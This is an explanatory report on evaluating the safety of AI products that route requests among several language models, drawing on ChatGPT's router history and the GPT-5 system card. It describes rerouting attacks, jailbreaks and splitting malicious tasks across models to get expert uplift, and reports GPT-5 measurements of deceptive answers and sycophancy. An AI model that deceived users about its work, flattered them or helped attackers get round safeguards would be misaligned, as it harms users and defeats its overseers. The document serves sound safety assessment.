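# Assessing the safety of AI products that route requests among several models

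## How a product chooses which model answers

Some AI products have several language models and choose which one answers each request. The models differ in capability, running cost and how well they resist misuse, but the user typically sees one name and one chat window. This makes safety harder to assess, because a good test result for one model may not hold for the answer a particular user gets.

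The best-known case is ChatGPT with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the kind of safety report developers usually publish with a new model, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a component that picks between them in real time. A reasoning model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. Each had a smaller "mini" version that took over once a user reached a usage limit, so any of four models could answer a message sent to "GPT-5".

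In a *routed product*, a router, a cascade or a fallback rule decides which of several models answers. The *router* is the component that reads a request and chooses the model. The *model pool* is the set of models that a request can reach. The *strong model* is the more generally capable model in the pool, and the *weak model* is the less capable one. Neither term implies anything about safety. For example, a weak model that refuses a dangerous request is safer on that request than a strong model that complies.

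### Four ways to reach a different model

The router chooses which model will answer before any model starts writing. In ChatGPT, it can send a question about the capital of Peru to a fast model and a request to find the flaw in a proof to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5 router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

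In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers first, and the product calls a stronger one only if a check finds that answer inadequate. Passing the request to the stronger model is called an *escalation*. In an online shop's help chat, a small model might answer a question about a late parcel, but its draft reply to a complicated refund dispute might fail the check and be escalated. The check can use the small model's own confidence score or a second model that grades the answer. The product can therefore choose a model based on an actual answer, whereas a router has to predict from the question which model is needed.

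A *fallback* is a switch between models triggered by a usage limit, an outage or a safety flag. For example, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting. The wording of their next request doesn't affect the switch.

In *safety routing*, the product sends a request to a particular model because the request looks sensitive or dangerous. For example, a user who has been chatting about work might write one message about not being able to cope, and a different model would answer it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described such a system in a September 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that ChatGPT routed each message separately, switched models only temporarily, and would name the active model if asked.

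These mechanisms can combine, so that a hard question is routed to the reasoning model but a mini model answers it because a limit has been reached. An assessor therefore wants to know the *routing share*, the fraction of requests of a stated kind that a given model receives.

### How a router decides

Most published work on routers deals with two models, one strong and one weak. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, set out the standard rule, which comes from an earlier routing project called RouteLLM. For a request $q$, the router estimates the probability $P_\theta(M_s \mid q)$ that the strong model $M_s$ would give a better answer than the weak model $M_w$. This is the strong model's win rate. The operator sets a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the router applies it:

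$$
q \text{ goes to } M_s \text{ exactly when } P_\theta(M_s \mid q) \ge \alpha
$$

Every other request goes to the weak model. A higher threshold therefore sends more requests there and saves money. A lower one buys quality.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the router is a classifier built on BERT, a small language model. It returns three probabilities: 0.4 that the strong model wins, 0.4 that the two tie, and 0.2 that the weak model wins. The win rate is 0.4, excluding ties, which makes sense because there is no reason to pay for the strong model if the weak one would do as well. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds so that half the requests in each test set would go to the strong model. For this router and a set of 72 open-ended questions, the threshold was about 0.506. Since 0.4 is below that, the weak model answers. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.35 to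 improve quality, the same question would go to the strong model.

Other routers estimate the win rate differently. One finds similar past requests and weighs which model people preferred on those. Another gives each model a score for the request and converts the difference into a probability. A third, a fine-tuned Llama model, predicts how the weak model's answer would rate on a scale from 1 to 5, and uses the chance of a rating below 4 as the win rate. On the same 72 questions, the thresholds that split traffic in half ranged from about 0.11 for the Llama router to 0.51 for the BERT router. A threshold therefore means almost nothing unless readers also know which router it applies to and which requests were used to set it.

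All of these designs trade expected quality against cost, and the GPT-5 router had similar aims. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Safety is not among the signals OpenAI listed, though the list may be incomplete.

If nobody tunes a router for safety, where harmful prompts go can depend on which router is used rather than on anyone's decision. Zhang and colleagues also computed the halfway thresholds on 250 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts written to extract answers that a model is trained to withhold. For the BERT router, the halfway threshold was 0.419 on harmful prompts and 0.506 on open-ended questions. An operator who had set that router to the open-ended threshold would therefore send at least half of the harmful prompts to the weak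 model. For the Llama router, the threshold was higher on harmful prompts (0.162) than on open-ended questions (0.113), so the same approach would send at least half of them to the strong model.

### Routing inside a single model

The word "router" can also mean a component inside a single model. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router, or gate, picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. The developer trains the experts and the gate together and releases them as one model, so a safety test of Mixtral covers all of it. In a routed product, the router sends each whole request to one of several models, which are trained separately and have their own weaknesses. A routed product can include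 a mixture-of-experts model. For example, the weak model in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues was a version of Mixtral.

### Which products route

ChatGPT is the largest product whose maker has described a router. NotDiamond sells routing to other companies, and Zhang and colleagues name Replicated as a customer. Amazon and Microsoft introduced routers for developers on their cloud platforms by 2025. This list is bound to be incomplete because it depends on what companies disclose. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune that outsiders cannot know whether GPT-4 already used routing (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

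Companies route requests among several models partly to save money. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the GPT-5 router saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year. There are also engineering reasons. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI platform Anyscale, told Goldman that a company with several models can upgrade one piece at a time without disturbing the rest. This may make the product harder to assess, since the model pool can change while the product keeps its name.

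### The ChatGPT router from launch to December 2026

OpenAI presented the GPT-5 router as a simplification. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called the old list of models a "very confusing mess", and the new default was a single system that switched between models automatically, although paying users could still select the reasoning model by hand. Goldman reported that users resented losing their favourite older models and what they saw as a loss of control, and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. In response, OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, gave users a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" on 12 August 2025. That day it also returned GPT-4o, the previous main model, to the model picker for everyone on a paid plan.

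Safety routing followed in September, when OpenAI began using reasoning models to answer conversations that showed signs of acute distress. On 3 October it started sending these conversations instead to an updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, which it said now handled them just as well and replied more quickly. The ordinary router was still in use with GPT-5.1 in November.

On 11 December 2025, with the release of GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on Free and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by Wired, puts the number affected in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. A short news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025),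 gives a more commercial explanation: the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, and it had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred speed. Both explanations could be true. Because of the change, a test of free ChatGPT from November 2025 sampled a different mix of models from one run in January 2026.

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it increasingly became optional. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu as "Auto-switch to Thinking". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from the middle of the year, still explained how to turn it on or off. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans, keeping only switches made for safety. As a result, according to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no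 longer changes the thinking level. At launch, such phrases had been one of the router's official inputs.

OpenAI changed its fallback models over the same period. In March 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it replaced the fallback for its Instant models in April and again in July. None of these three fallback models appeared in the model picker, but Free and Go users got GPT-5.4 mini when they chose "Thinking" from a menu, and Enterprise customers could make it the default for automatic routing.

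OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning capabilities into a single model "in the near future". An August 2026 update was a step towards this, bringing the tone and behaviour of Instant and Thinking closer together, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Since 7 October 2026, GPT-6 Sol has powered every setting from Instant to Extra High for paying users, and only the Pro setting uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI began to bring a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chats in late November.

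This completes most of the merger OpenAI promised fourteen months earlier, but the settings are still not interchangeable for a safety test. OpenAI argues in the system card that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to get around safety rules, so the same model could well behave differently at Instant and at Extra High.

At the end of November 2026, ChatGPT still routed requests among several models, though the router that sorted questions by difficulty had largely gone. Users who reach a Thinking limit may continue on another model, and ChatGPT Voice can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. Other automatic changes depend on the plan. OpenAI's help pages *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describe those for workplaces and schools.

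| Plan | Model behind Instant | Automatic changes, apart from usage limits |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna | None by difficulty; the "Think" button uses the same model |
| Plus, Pro | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.2 where it has arrived | Switches for safety |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | Extra reasoning while Instant is selected; a setting controls this |
| Enterprise, Edu | GPT-6 Sol | Switches to more thinking only in workspaces with specialised medical routing; older models may also route for safety or personal finance |

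Two entries are less certain than they look. For Free and Go users, OpenAI names GPT-6 Luna in its October release note but GPT-5.6 Luna in its late-November help page. The October version of that help page also had a sentence about switching for safety on Plus and Pro, which is missing from the November version. OpenAI may just have shortened the page, since the September release note makes the same point and no later note up to the end of October withdraws it. An assessor who needs to know whether safety routing is still running should ask OpenAI or test for it.

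## Stating what the risk claim covers

A company that calls a routed product "safe enough" could mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. Most of these claims involve a *failure rate*, the fraction of test requests to which a model or product gives an unsafe answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate means little until the tester has settled what counts as unsafe, what population of requests the test set represents, and under what conditions people can send them. For a routed product, those conditions include the subscription plan, settings and usage limits, since each can change which model answers.

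| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The flagship model rarely gives unsafe answers to harmful requests | Tests of that model alone |
| Unsafe answers are rare in ordinary use | A representative sample of conversations, with the product choosing the models as usual |
| The product rarely complies with harmful requests | Harmful requests sent through the product, or routing shares and failure rates that both come from harmful requests |
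| Even a user who can choose the model rarely succeeds | Tests of every model that user can reach, on the same harmful requests |
| No model in the pool is capable of giving seriously dangerous help | Capability tests of every model, run so that refusals do not hide what it can do |

The flagship claim is based on a *model-level* result, which comes from testing one model alone. The claim holds for a customer whose requests all go to that model. A *product-level* result comes from testing the whole product as users encounter it.

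The same product can have very different failure rates in ordinary use and on harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the product fails on 7.3% of those and never on a harmless one. Then about 7 answers in every 100,000 are unsafe. A company could truthfully publish either rate, so readers need to know which requests the published rate covers.

For the capability claim, the assessor assumes that somebody will eventually get past a model's safety training, and asks how much help that person would then receive. The assessor therefore has to test every model in the pool, including any fallback models that never appear in the menu. A developer can test a version of each model that it has trained not to refuse. Outsiders usually have to use jailbreaks, or ask questions the model will answer that are close to the dangerous ones.

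### The product's failure rate as a weighted average

An assessor who has results for the separate models can combine them. Let $s_i$ be the routing share of model $i$, and let $f_i$ be its failure rate on the requests it actually receives. Out of $N$ requests, model $i$ answers $s_iN$ and gives $s_if_iN$ unsafe answers. Adding up the unsafe answers from all the models and dividing by $N$ gives the product's failure rate:

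$$
F = \sum_i s_i f_i
$$

In a cascade, the model that counts is the one whose answer the user sees.

The condition "on the requests it actually receives" matters because a router does not assign requests at random. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the strong model failed on 10.4% of 250 harmful prompts and the weak model on 76%. If each model had received a random half, the product would have failed on about 43.2%. With four routers that each split the prompts about evenly, they measured failure rates between 40.4% and 45.2%. Chance probably explains part of that spread, which amounts to 12 prompts, but the routers also differed in which prompts they sent to each model. When an attack on one router raised the weak model's share to 96.2%, the same calculation gives 73.5%, and they measured 73.4%. The two figures are close because so few prompts went to the strong model that it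 hardly mattered which ones they were.

The shares must also be measured on harmful requests. Routers respond to the topic and wording of a request, and harmful requests differ from everyday ones in both. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, 2025) found that two open-source routers sent nearly all simple maths and coding questions to the strong model but only 4% and 8% of harmful prompts. In their tests, the weak model complied with every plainly worded harmful prompt and the strong model with none. An assessor who used the shares for coding questions would have predicted almost no failures, but the first router's 4% share for harmful prompts implies a failure rate of about 96%.

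### A worked example

Consider an invented product with two models. On harmful requests, the strong model fails 1% of the time and the weak model 8%. The weak model receives 60% of all traffic but 90% of harmful requests, perhaps because harmful requests tend to be short and look easy. The assessor could arrive at four different figures:

| Basis of the figure | Calculation | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 20 tries |
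|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship model only | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Shares from all traffic | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% | 5.2% | 66% |
| Shares from harmful requests | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 8% | 7.3% | 78% |
| User who always gets the weak model | 8% | 8% | 81% |

The product's true rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests is 7.3%. It would give 73 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests, while someone relying on the flagship result would expect 10. A company could easily arrive at 5.2% by mistake, because it is likely to know its overall traffic shares. That figure combines failure rates on harmful requests with traffic shares from mostly harmless ones, so it doesn't describe any actual group of requests.

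A user might reach the weak model by choosing it from a menu or by using up an allowance. A user might also use a *rerouting attack*, changing the text of a request so that the router picks a different model. The weak model's share then rises to 100%, and the rate rises to 8%.

The last column uses a standard formula. If each try has the same chance $p$ of producing an unsafe answer, and the tries are independent, the chance that all $K$ tries are safe is $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is therefore

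$$
1-(1-p)^K
$$

The chance of at least one failure in $K$ independent tries, each with failure probability $p$, is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. For $K = 20$, this is about 18% when $p = 0.01$ and about 78% when $p = 0.073$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries, and recommends that testers report cumulative failure as well as the result of a single try. Cumulative and single-try rates shouldn't be compared, though. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 chances per request and its rival had one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

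### Where the assumptions can fail

The example applies each model's overall failure rate to the requests that model receives. But the router might send the strong model the most cleverly disguised requests, and that model might fail on 5% of them. The product's failure rate would then rise from 7.3% to 7.7%, even though the strong model's average over all harmful requests could still be 1%. The error would be much larger if the strong model received more of the traffic.

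It also assumes that the strong model is safer on every kind of harmful request. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested how well the choice of a safest model carries over to new kinds of request, using 44 models and 393 requests in seven categories of harm. They chose the model with the fewest harmful answers in some categories and scored it on held-back categories. It gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the held-back requests on average, although in every held-back group at least one model gave none. When they held back requests at random instead, so that the same categories appeared on both sides, the gap between the chosen model and the best one shrank to about 3 percentage points. Most of the problem was therefore *distribution shift*, a difference between the requests that developers use to tune or test a system and those it later receives. An assessor should not assume that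 a model that is safer on fraud, for example, is also safer on self-harm.

A third source of error is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is unsafe. The judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both give unsafe answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge overcounts unsafe answers from one system, reporting 60%, and undercounts them from the other, reporting 46%. In a routed product, evaluators could mistake such differences in the judge's errors for differences between the models.

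The 78% figure for 20 tries is correct for 20 different harmful requests drawn at random from the population behind the 7.3% figure. It is too high for one person who sends the same request 20 times, if the router always sends identical text to the same model. That person would have a 90% chance of getting the weak model every time and a 10% chance of getting the strong one every time, which gives an average of 75%. If each model also always failed on the same requests and never on the rest, repeating a request would not raise the figure above 7.3%.

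Real models fall between these extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. If every answer had carried a 1.6% chance of being harmful, that figure would have been practically 100%, so the chance must have differed widely between requests. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%. Two models that fail equally often on one try may therefore fail at quite different rates when a user keeps trying.

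*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the mathematics behind this. For one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of independent tries. Averaged over requests with different success rates, that chance can shrink much more slowly. Both results apply to repeating the same request, but a determined attacker would also learn from each refusal and change the wording, so the simple formula can underestimate the chance of success. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

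Repeated tries also magnify judging errors. If each request is tried 20 times, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will report at least one failure on 18% of requests, even for a model that never fails. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama 2 for each of 50 harmful requests. A check that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, while a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

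### Why the weakest model need not set the risk

The worked example counts every unsafe answer equally, but an answer does damage only if the model is both willing and able to help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents a scoring method that accounts for both, so a model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense gets a low score.

Accounting for each model's capability can reverse the result in the example. Suppose users send 100,000 harmful requests, with the same routing shares and compliance rates as before. In one case, all the requests are for something easy that either model can write, such as an abusive message. In the other, they are all for expert help that the weak model almost never gets right.

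| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests complied with | 7,200 | 100 |
| Usable answers, easy task | 6,480 (90% of those) | 95 (95%) |
| Usable answers, hard task | about 7 (0.1%) | 50 (50%) |

The strong model sees far fewer requests than the weak model and complies far less often, so the weak model gives 72 compliant answers for every one from the strong model. The strong model therefore produces more usable answers only when its compliant answers are more than 72 times as likely to work. On the easy task, the weak model produces almost 99% of the usable answers. On the hard task, the strong model produces seven times as many as the weak one.

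A malicious user seeking expert help on the hard task would try to steer requests to the strong model, even though it has the lower failure rate. The product gives about 57 usable answers under normal routing, compared with 8 if every request went to the weak model and 500 if every request went to the strong one. An assessor who tested only whether users could steer requests to the weak model would miss this strategy.

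A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, which offers some protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection shrinks as models improve. Jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but the far more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%.

### Misuse that combines several models

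The discussion so far has assumed that each harmful result comes from one answer by one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this assumption is too narrow. A strong model may refuse a malicious task that a weak model isn't good enough to do. The user can then split the work, giving the strong model the difficult parts that look harmless and the weak model the easy parts that are plainly malicious. Across several kinds of task, pairs of models succeeded much more often than either model alone, even though the strong model did nothing that its safety training was meant to prevent.

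The weighted average cannot capture this, since every answer from the strong model may count as safe, and neither can testing each model separately. The experiments were limited because the tasks were mostly synthetic and another language model graded many of the results. The researchers also did not try every available jailbreak on the strong models, so combining models was not necessarily the most effective attack.

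Later work supports the finding on newer models. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) define *misuse uplift* as an attacker's success rate with a strong model's help minus the success rate of a weak but willing model alone. A test can detect much uplift only if the weak model usually fails the task. Many existing safety tests are too easy, so the team built a set of questions that weak models get wrong and that safety-trained models tend to refuse. Attackers who split up the work got substantial uplift from strong models, including GPT-5, which refused nearly all the questions when asked directly.

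The weak model in these studies does not have to be part of the product. An attacker can download a weak model, while a strong model's help is harder to get, so removing the weak model from a pool may do little against this threat. Brown and colleagues suggest monitoring a user's requests over time instead of judging each one alone. In a routed product, this monitoring would presumably have to combine the records of all the models, because related requests could otherwise end up in separate logs.

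### Weakest model or average traffic?

Security researchers often say that a system is only as safe as its weakest part, and Zhang and colleagues apply this to routed products. The argument is strong when a deliberate attacker wants something that every model can provide. The attacker can try different wordings, use up allowances and keep going after a refusal, and needs only one success. The weakest-model figure also stays valid if the operator changes the routing threshold to save money but keeps the same models, while the 7.3% in the worked example would no longer hold.

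But the figure can badly overstate the risk when users cannot influence which model receives their requests. If the weak model received only 1% of harmful requests, the product in the example would fail on 1.07% of them rather than 8%.

It is also not a strict upper limit. As Bhatti and Vaddina note, the expected harm from mixing models in fixed proportions is a weighted average of the models' own rates, but a router that reads each request can produce a rate above or below all of them. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of harmful requests, and never on the same ones. A perfect router would reduce the failure rate to zero, while the worst possible router, or a user who knew which requests each model fails on, would raise it to 10%.

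The case for averaging over real traffic is strongest for harms that nobody is trying to cause, such as poor medical advice or a careless reply to someone in distress. The people affected aren't trying to steer the router, and how many are affected depends on how often each model answers. Suppose a fallback model gives bad advice in 5% of its answers but handles only one conversation in 1,000, while the main model gives bad advice in 0.5% of its answers and handles the rest. The main model then gives about 100 times as many bad answers as the fallback, so a company that focused on the fallback would be fixing the smaller problem.

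Developers can estimate this average quite well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply, and having a new model write another. Its studies covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although some errors were far larger. Outside auditors can do something similar with public conversations, but less accurately. All the ChatGPT traffic in the studies came from OpenAI's reasoning models, so the results supply only one part of the weighted average for ChatGPT as a whole.

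The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, with millions of interactions a day, even a low success rate for deliberate attacks produces a steady stream of harmful answers.

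Forecasting can narrow this gap. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each request's chance of producing a harmful answer and extrapolated from the highest chances, which often account for much of the risk. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones and that attackers would not adapt. OpenAI says that its simulations do not replace adversarial testing for rare, severe risks.

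The average is therefore the better measure of accidental harm, and the model with the weakest safeguards is a reasonable, if cautious, guide to easy misuse by people who can steer the routing or keep retrying. Neither is enough for threats where one success could be catastrophic, such as expert help with a biological weapon. For those, the assessor needs to know the most dangerous capability in the pool, how hard it is to make that model comply, and how much its harmless-looking answers would help someone who already has a less capable model that complies.

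## How the GPT-5 system card reported a routed product

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as "a unified system" in its August 2025 system card, but it reported nearly all its safety results separately for each model. Anyone using the card to assess ChatGPT therefore has to check which model each figure describes.

Most of the card is about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, and gpt-5-main, the fast one. In an appendix, OpenAI reports four standard safety tests of three smaller models: gpt-5-main-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. The tests use requests for forbidden content, longer conversations that resemble real use, jailbreaks, and prompts that combine text with an image. The two mini models matter for ChatGPT because it used them as fallbacks. OpenAI made the nano model for developers to use through the API, not for ChatGPT.

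ChatGPT also had a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which gave gpt-5-thinking extra computing power to work on an answer in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for this setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". It did measure the setting's biological capabilities, because the extra computation can raise scores.

### Comparisons with earlier models

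OpenAI mostly compared each model with the one it replaced, gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. This is a sensible way to check whether an upgrade made anything worse, but readers can learn little from it about the gap between the two new models, which is what matters when a router chooses between them. For example, on prompts typical of ChatGPT, the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. These percentages have different baselines, so averaging them does not give an error rate for the product.

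Several of the regressions were in the fast model, which by OpenAI's account answered most questions. OpenAI tested both models on "production benchmarks", difficult multi-turn conversations that resemble real traffic. The reasoning model generally matched or beat o3. The fast model handled illicit requests better than GPT-4o did, but it was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and judged the violations to be of low severity. The fast model also got worse at prioritizing OpenAI's and developers' instructions over a user's, which OpenAI promised to fix.

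OpenAI left the fast model, gpt-5-main, out of some tests. To measure deception, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete, for instance by disabling its tools, and checked whether it admitted this. The model was deceptive in 17% of the coding cases, compared with 47% for o3. OpenAI also used a monitor to read the model's reasoning in conversations representative of real use, and the monitor flagged deception in 2.1% of responses. There is no such figure for gpt-5-main, so the 2.1% is not an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that non-reasoning models may have similar problems, which are harder to study without a chain of thought.

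The system card covered sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, in more detail. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured gpt-5-main on live traffic in early trials, and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Live traffic is better evidence about a product than a fixed test set, but these trials also measured a single model.

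### What the jailbreak results imply for the product

The two models can be compared directly on the jailbreak test because OpenAI published figures for both in the same categories. The testers inserted known jailbreaks into requests for forbidden content and used language models to grade the answers. OpenAI calls the test StrongReject, after the research project mentioned in the previous section, but its graders checked only whether an answer broke OpenAI's policies, not how useful it would be to a criminal.

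| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking: safe | gpt-5-thinking: unsafe | gpt-5-main: safe | gpt-5-main: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.934 | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.978 | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.967 | 3.3% |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, did worse than the reasoning model in every category, and on illicit requests it failed about 13 times as often. OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-main was "close to parity with GPT-4o", which is true, but a reader would not learn from this comment about the gap between the two GPT-5 models.

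To turn these figures into one for the product, an assessor needs the routing shares. Let $m$ be the fraction of the illicit prompts that gpt-5-main answers, and suppose that gpt-5-thinking answers the rest. The weighted average from the previous section becomes

$$
F = 0.5\% \times (1-m) + 6.6\% \times m = 0.5\% + 6.1\% \times m
$$

If the router sent 10% of these prompts to the fast model, the product would fail on about 1.1% of them. At 50% it would fail on about 3.6%, and at 90% on about 6.0%. OpenAI did not publish the share $m$ in the card, so an assessor can only place the rate between 0.5% and 6.6%. For violence the range is 0.1% to 5.2%.

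It is hard to guess where in the range the product fell. The router's choice depended partly on the complexity of a conversation, and a jailbreak can turn a one-line request into a page of role-play. The router might send the longer version to the reasoning model and the plain one to the fast model, so an assessor would have to measure $m$ on the jailbroken prompts themselves.

The range depends on assumptions. A user who had reached a limit would get a mini model, so the range would also have to include that model's rate. If the router sent each model exactly the prompts it fails on, the product could fail on as many as 7.1% of the illicit prompts, the sum of the two rates. That is unlikely, and it would make little difference to the overall result.

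The small failure rates are less precise because OpenAI rounded its scores to three decimal places. A published 0.999 could mean a failure rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%. On violence, the fast model therefore failed somewhere between 34 and 105 times as often as the reasoning model, a range that includes the ratio of 52 calculated from the published scores.

Chance adds to the uncertainty, and OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error for this test. If it graded 1,000 answers about violence, a score of 0.999 would mean a single unsafe answer, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. The fast model would still be worse, but by a factor of about nine. The 5.2% rate at the upper end of the range would be much more certain, since it would be based on 52 unsafe answers.

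### Where the smaller model did better

In some of OpenAI's results, the mini models were at least as capable as the large ones, and in some they were at least as safe.

The GPT-5 system card reports results from a cyber range, five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times. Without help, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the one called Simple Privilege Escalation twice. When given a rough plan, the mini model solved that scenario consistently and two others occasionally. It also became the first model to solve Online Retailer, one of the harder scenarios. With the same plan, gpt-5-thinking infrequently solved two of the easier scenarios.

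OpenAI attributes the result to gpt-5-thinking typically stopping sooner. If so, the large model may have had the ability but not used it, and a different prompt might reverse the result. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high cyber risk, and the two performed about equally on a separate set of more than 100 hacking puzzles. Still, an assessor looking for the most dangerous cyber capability in the pool would have missed the stronger result by testing only the flagship.

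The mini model also gave fewer unsafe answers to biological questions. OpenAI used two sets of prompts. Biologists with relevant PhDs wrote the first set to extract dangerous information, and OpenAI filtered the second from prompts resembling real traffic.

| Prompts | o3: safe | gpt-5-thinking: safe | gpt-5-thinking-mini: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by expert testers | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
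| Resembling real traffic, adversarial | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

On the experts' prompts, gpt-5-thinking failed 7.9% of the time and the mini model 6.4%. The difference is small and, without the number of prompts, we can't rule out chance, though the mini model also failed less often on the second set. The mini model may be more cautious, or it may lack the dangerous details it would need to give a harmful answer.

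On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the mini model answered 26% incorrectly, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 47% for gpt-5-main. It also gave fewer correct answers (22%, compared with 55% and 46%) because it declined to answer about half the questions. The mini model might therefore suit someone who is more concerned about avoiding false information than about getting an answer.

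On the hardest part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%, its mini version 40.3% and gpt-5-main, the fast model, 25.5%. A user who hits a usage limit and falls back from gpt-5-thinking to the mini version would get a model that scores about 6 points lower, while a user routed to gpt-5-main would get one that scores about 21 points lower. For an assessor interested in medical advice, ordinary routing is therefore a bigger concern than usage limits.

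### Which models the biological safeguards covered

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, calls for extra safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability in biology. A model meets this threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this and described the model as "on the cusp", but as a precaution treated it as High.

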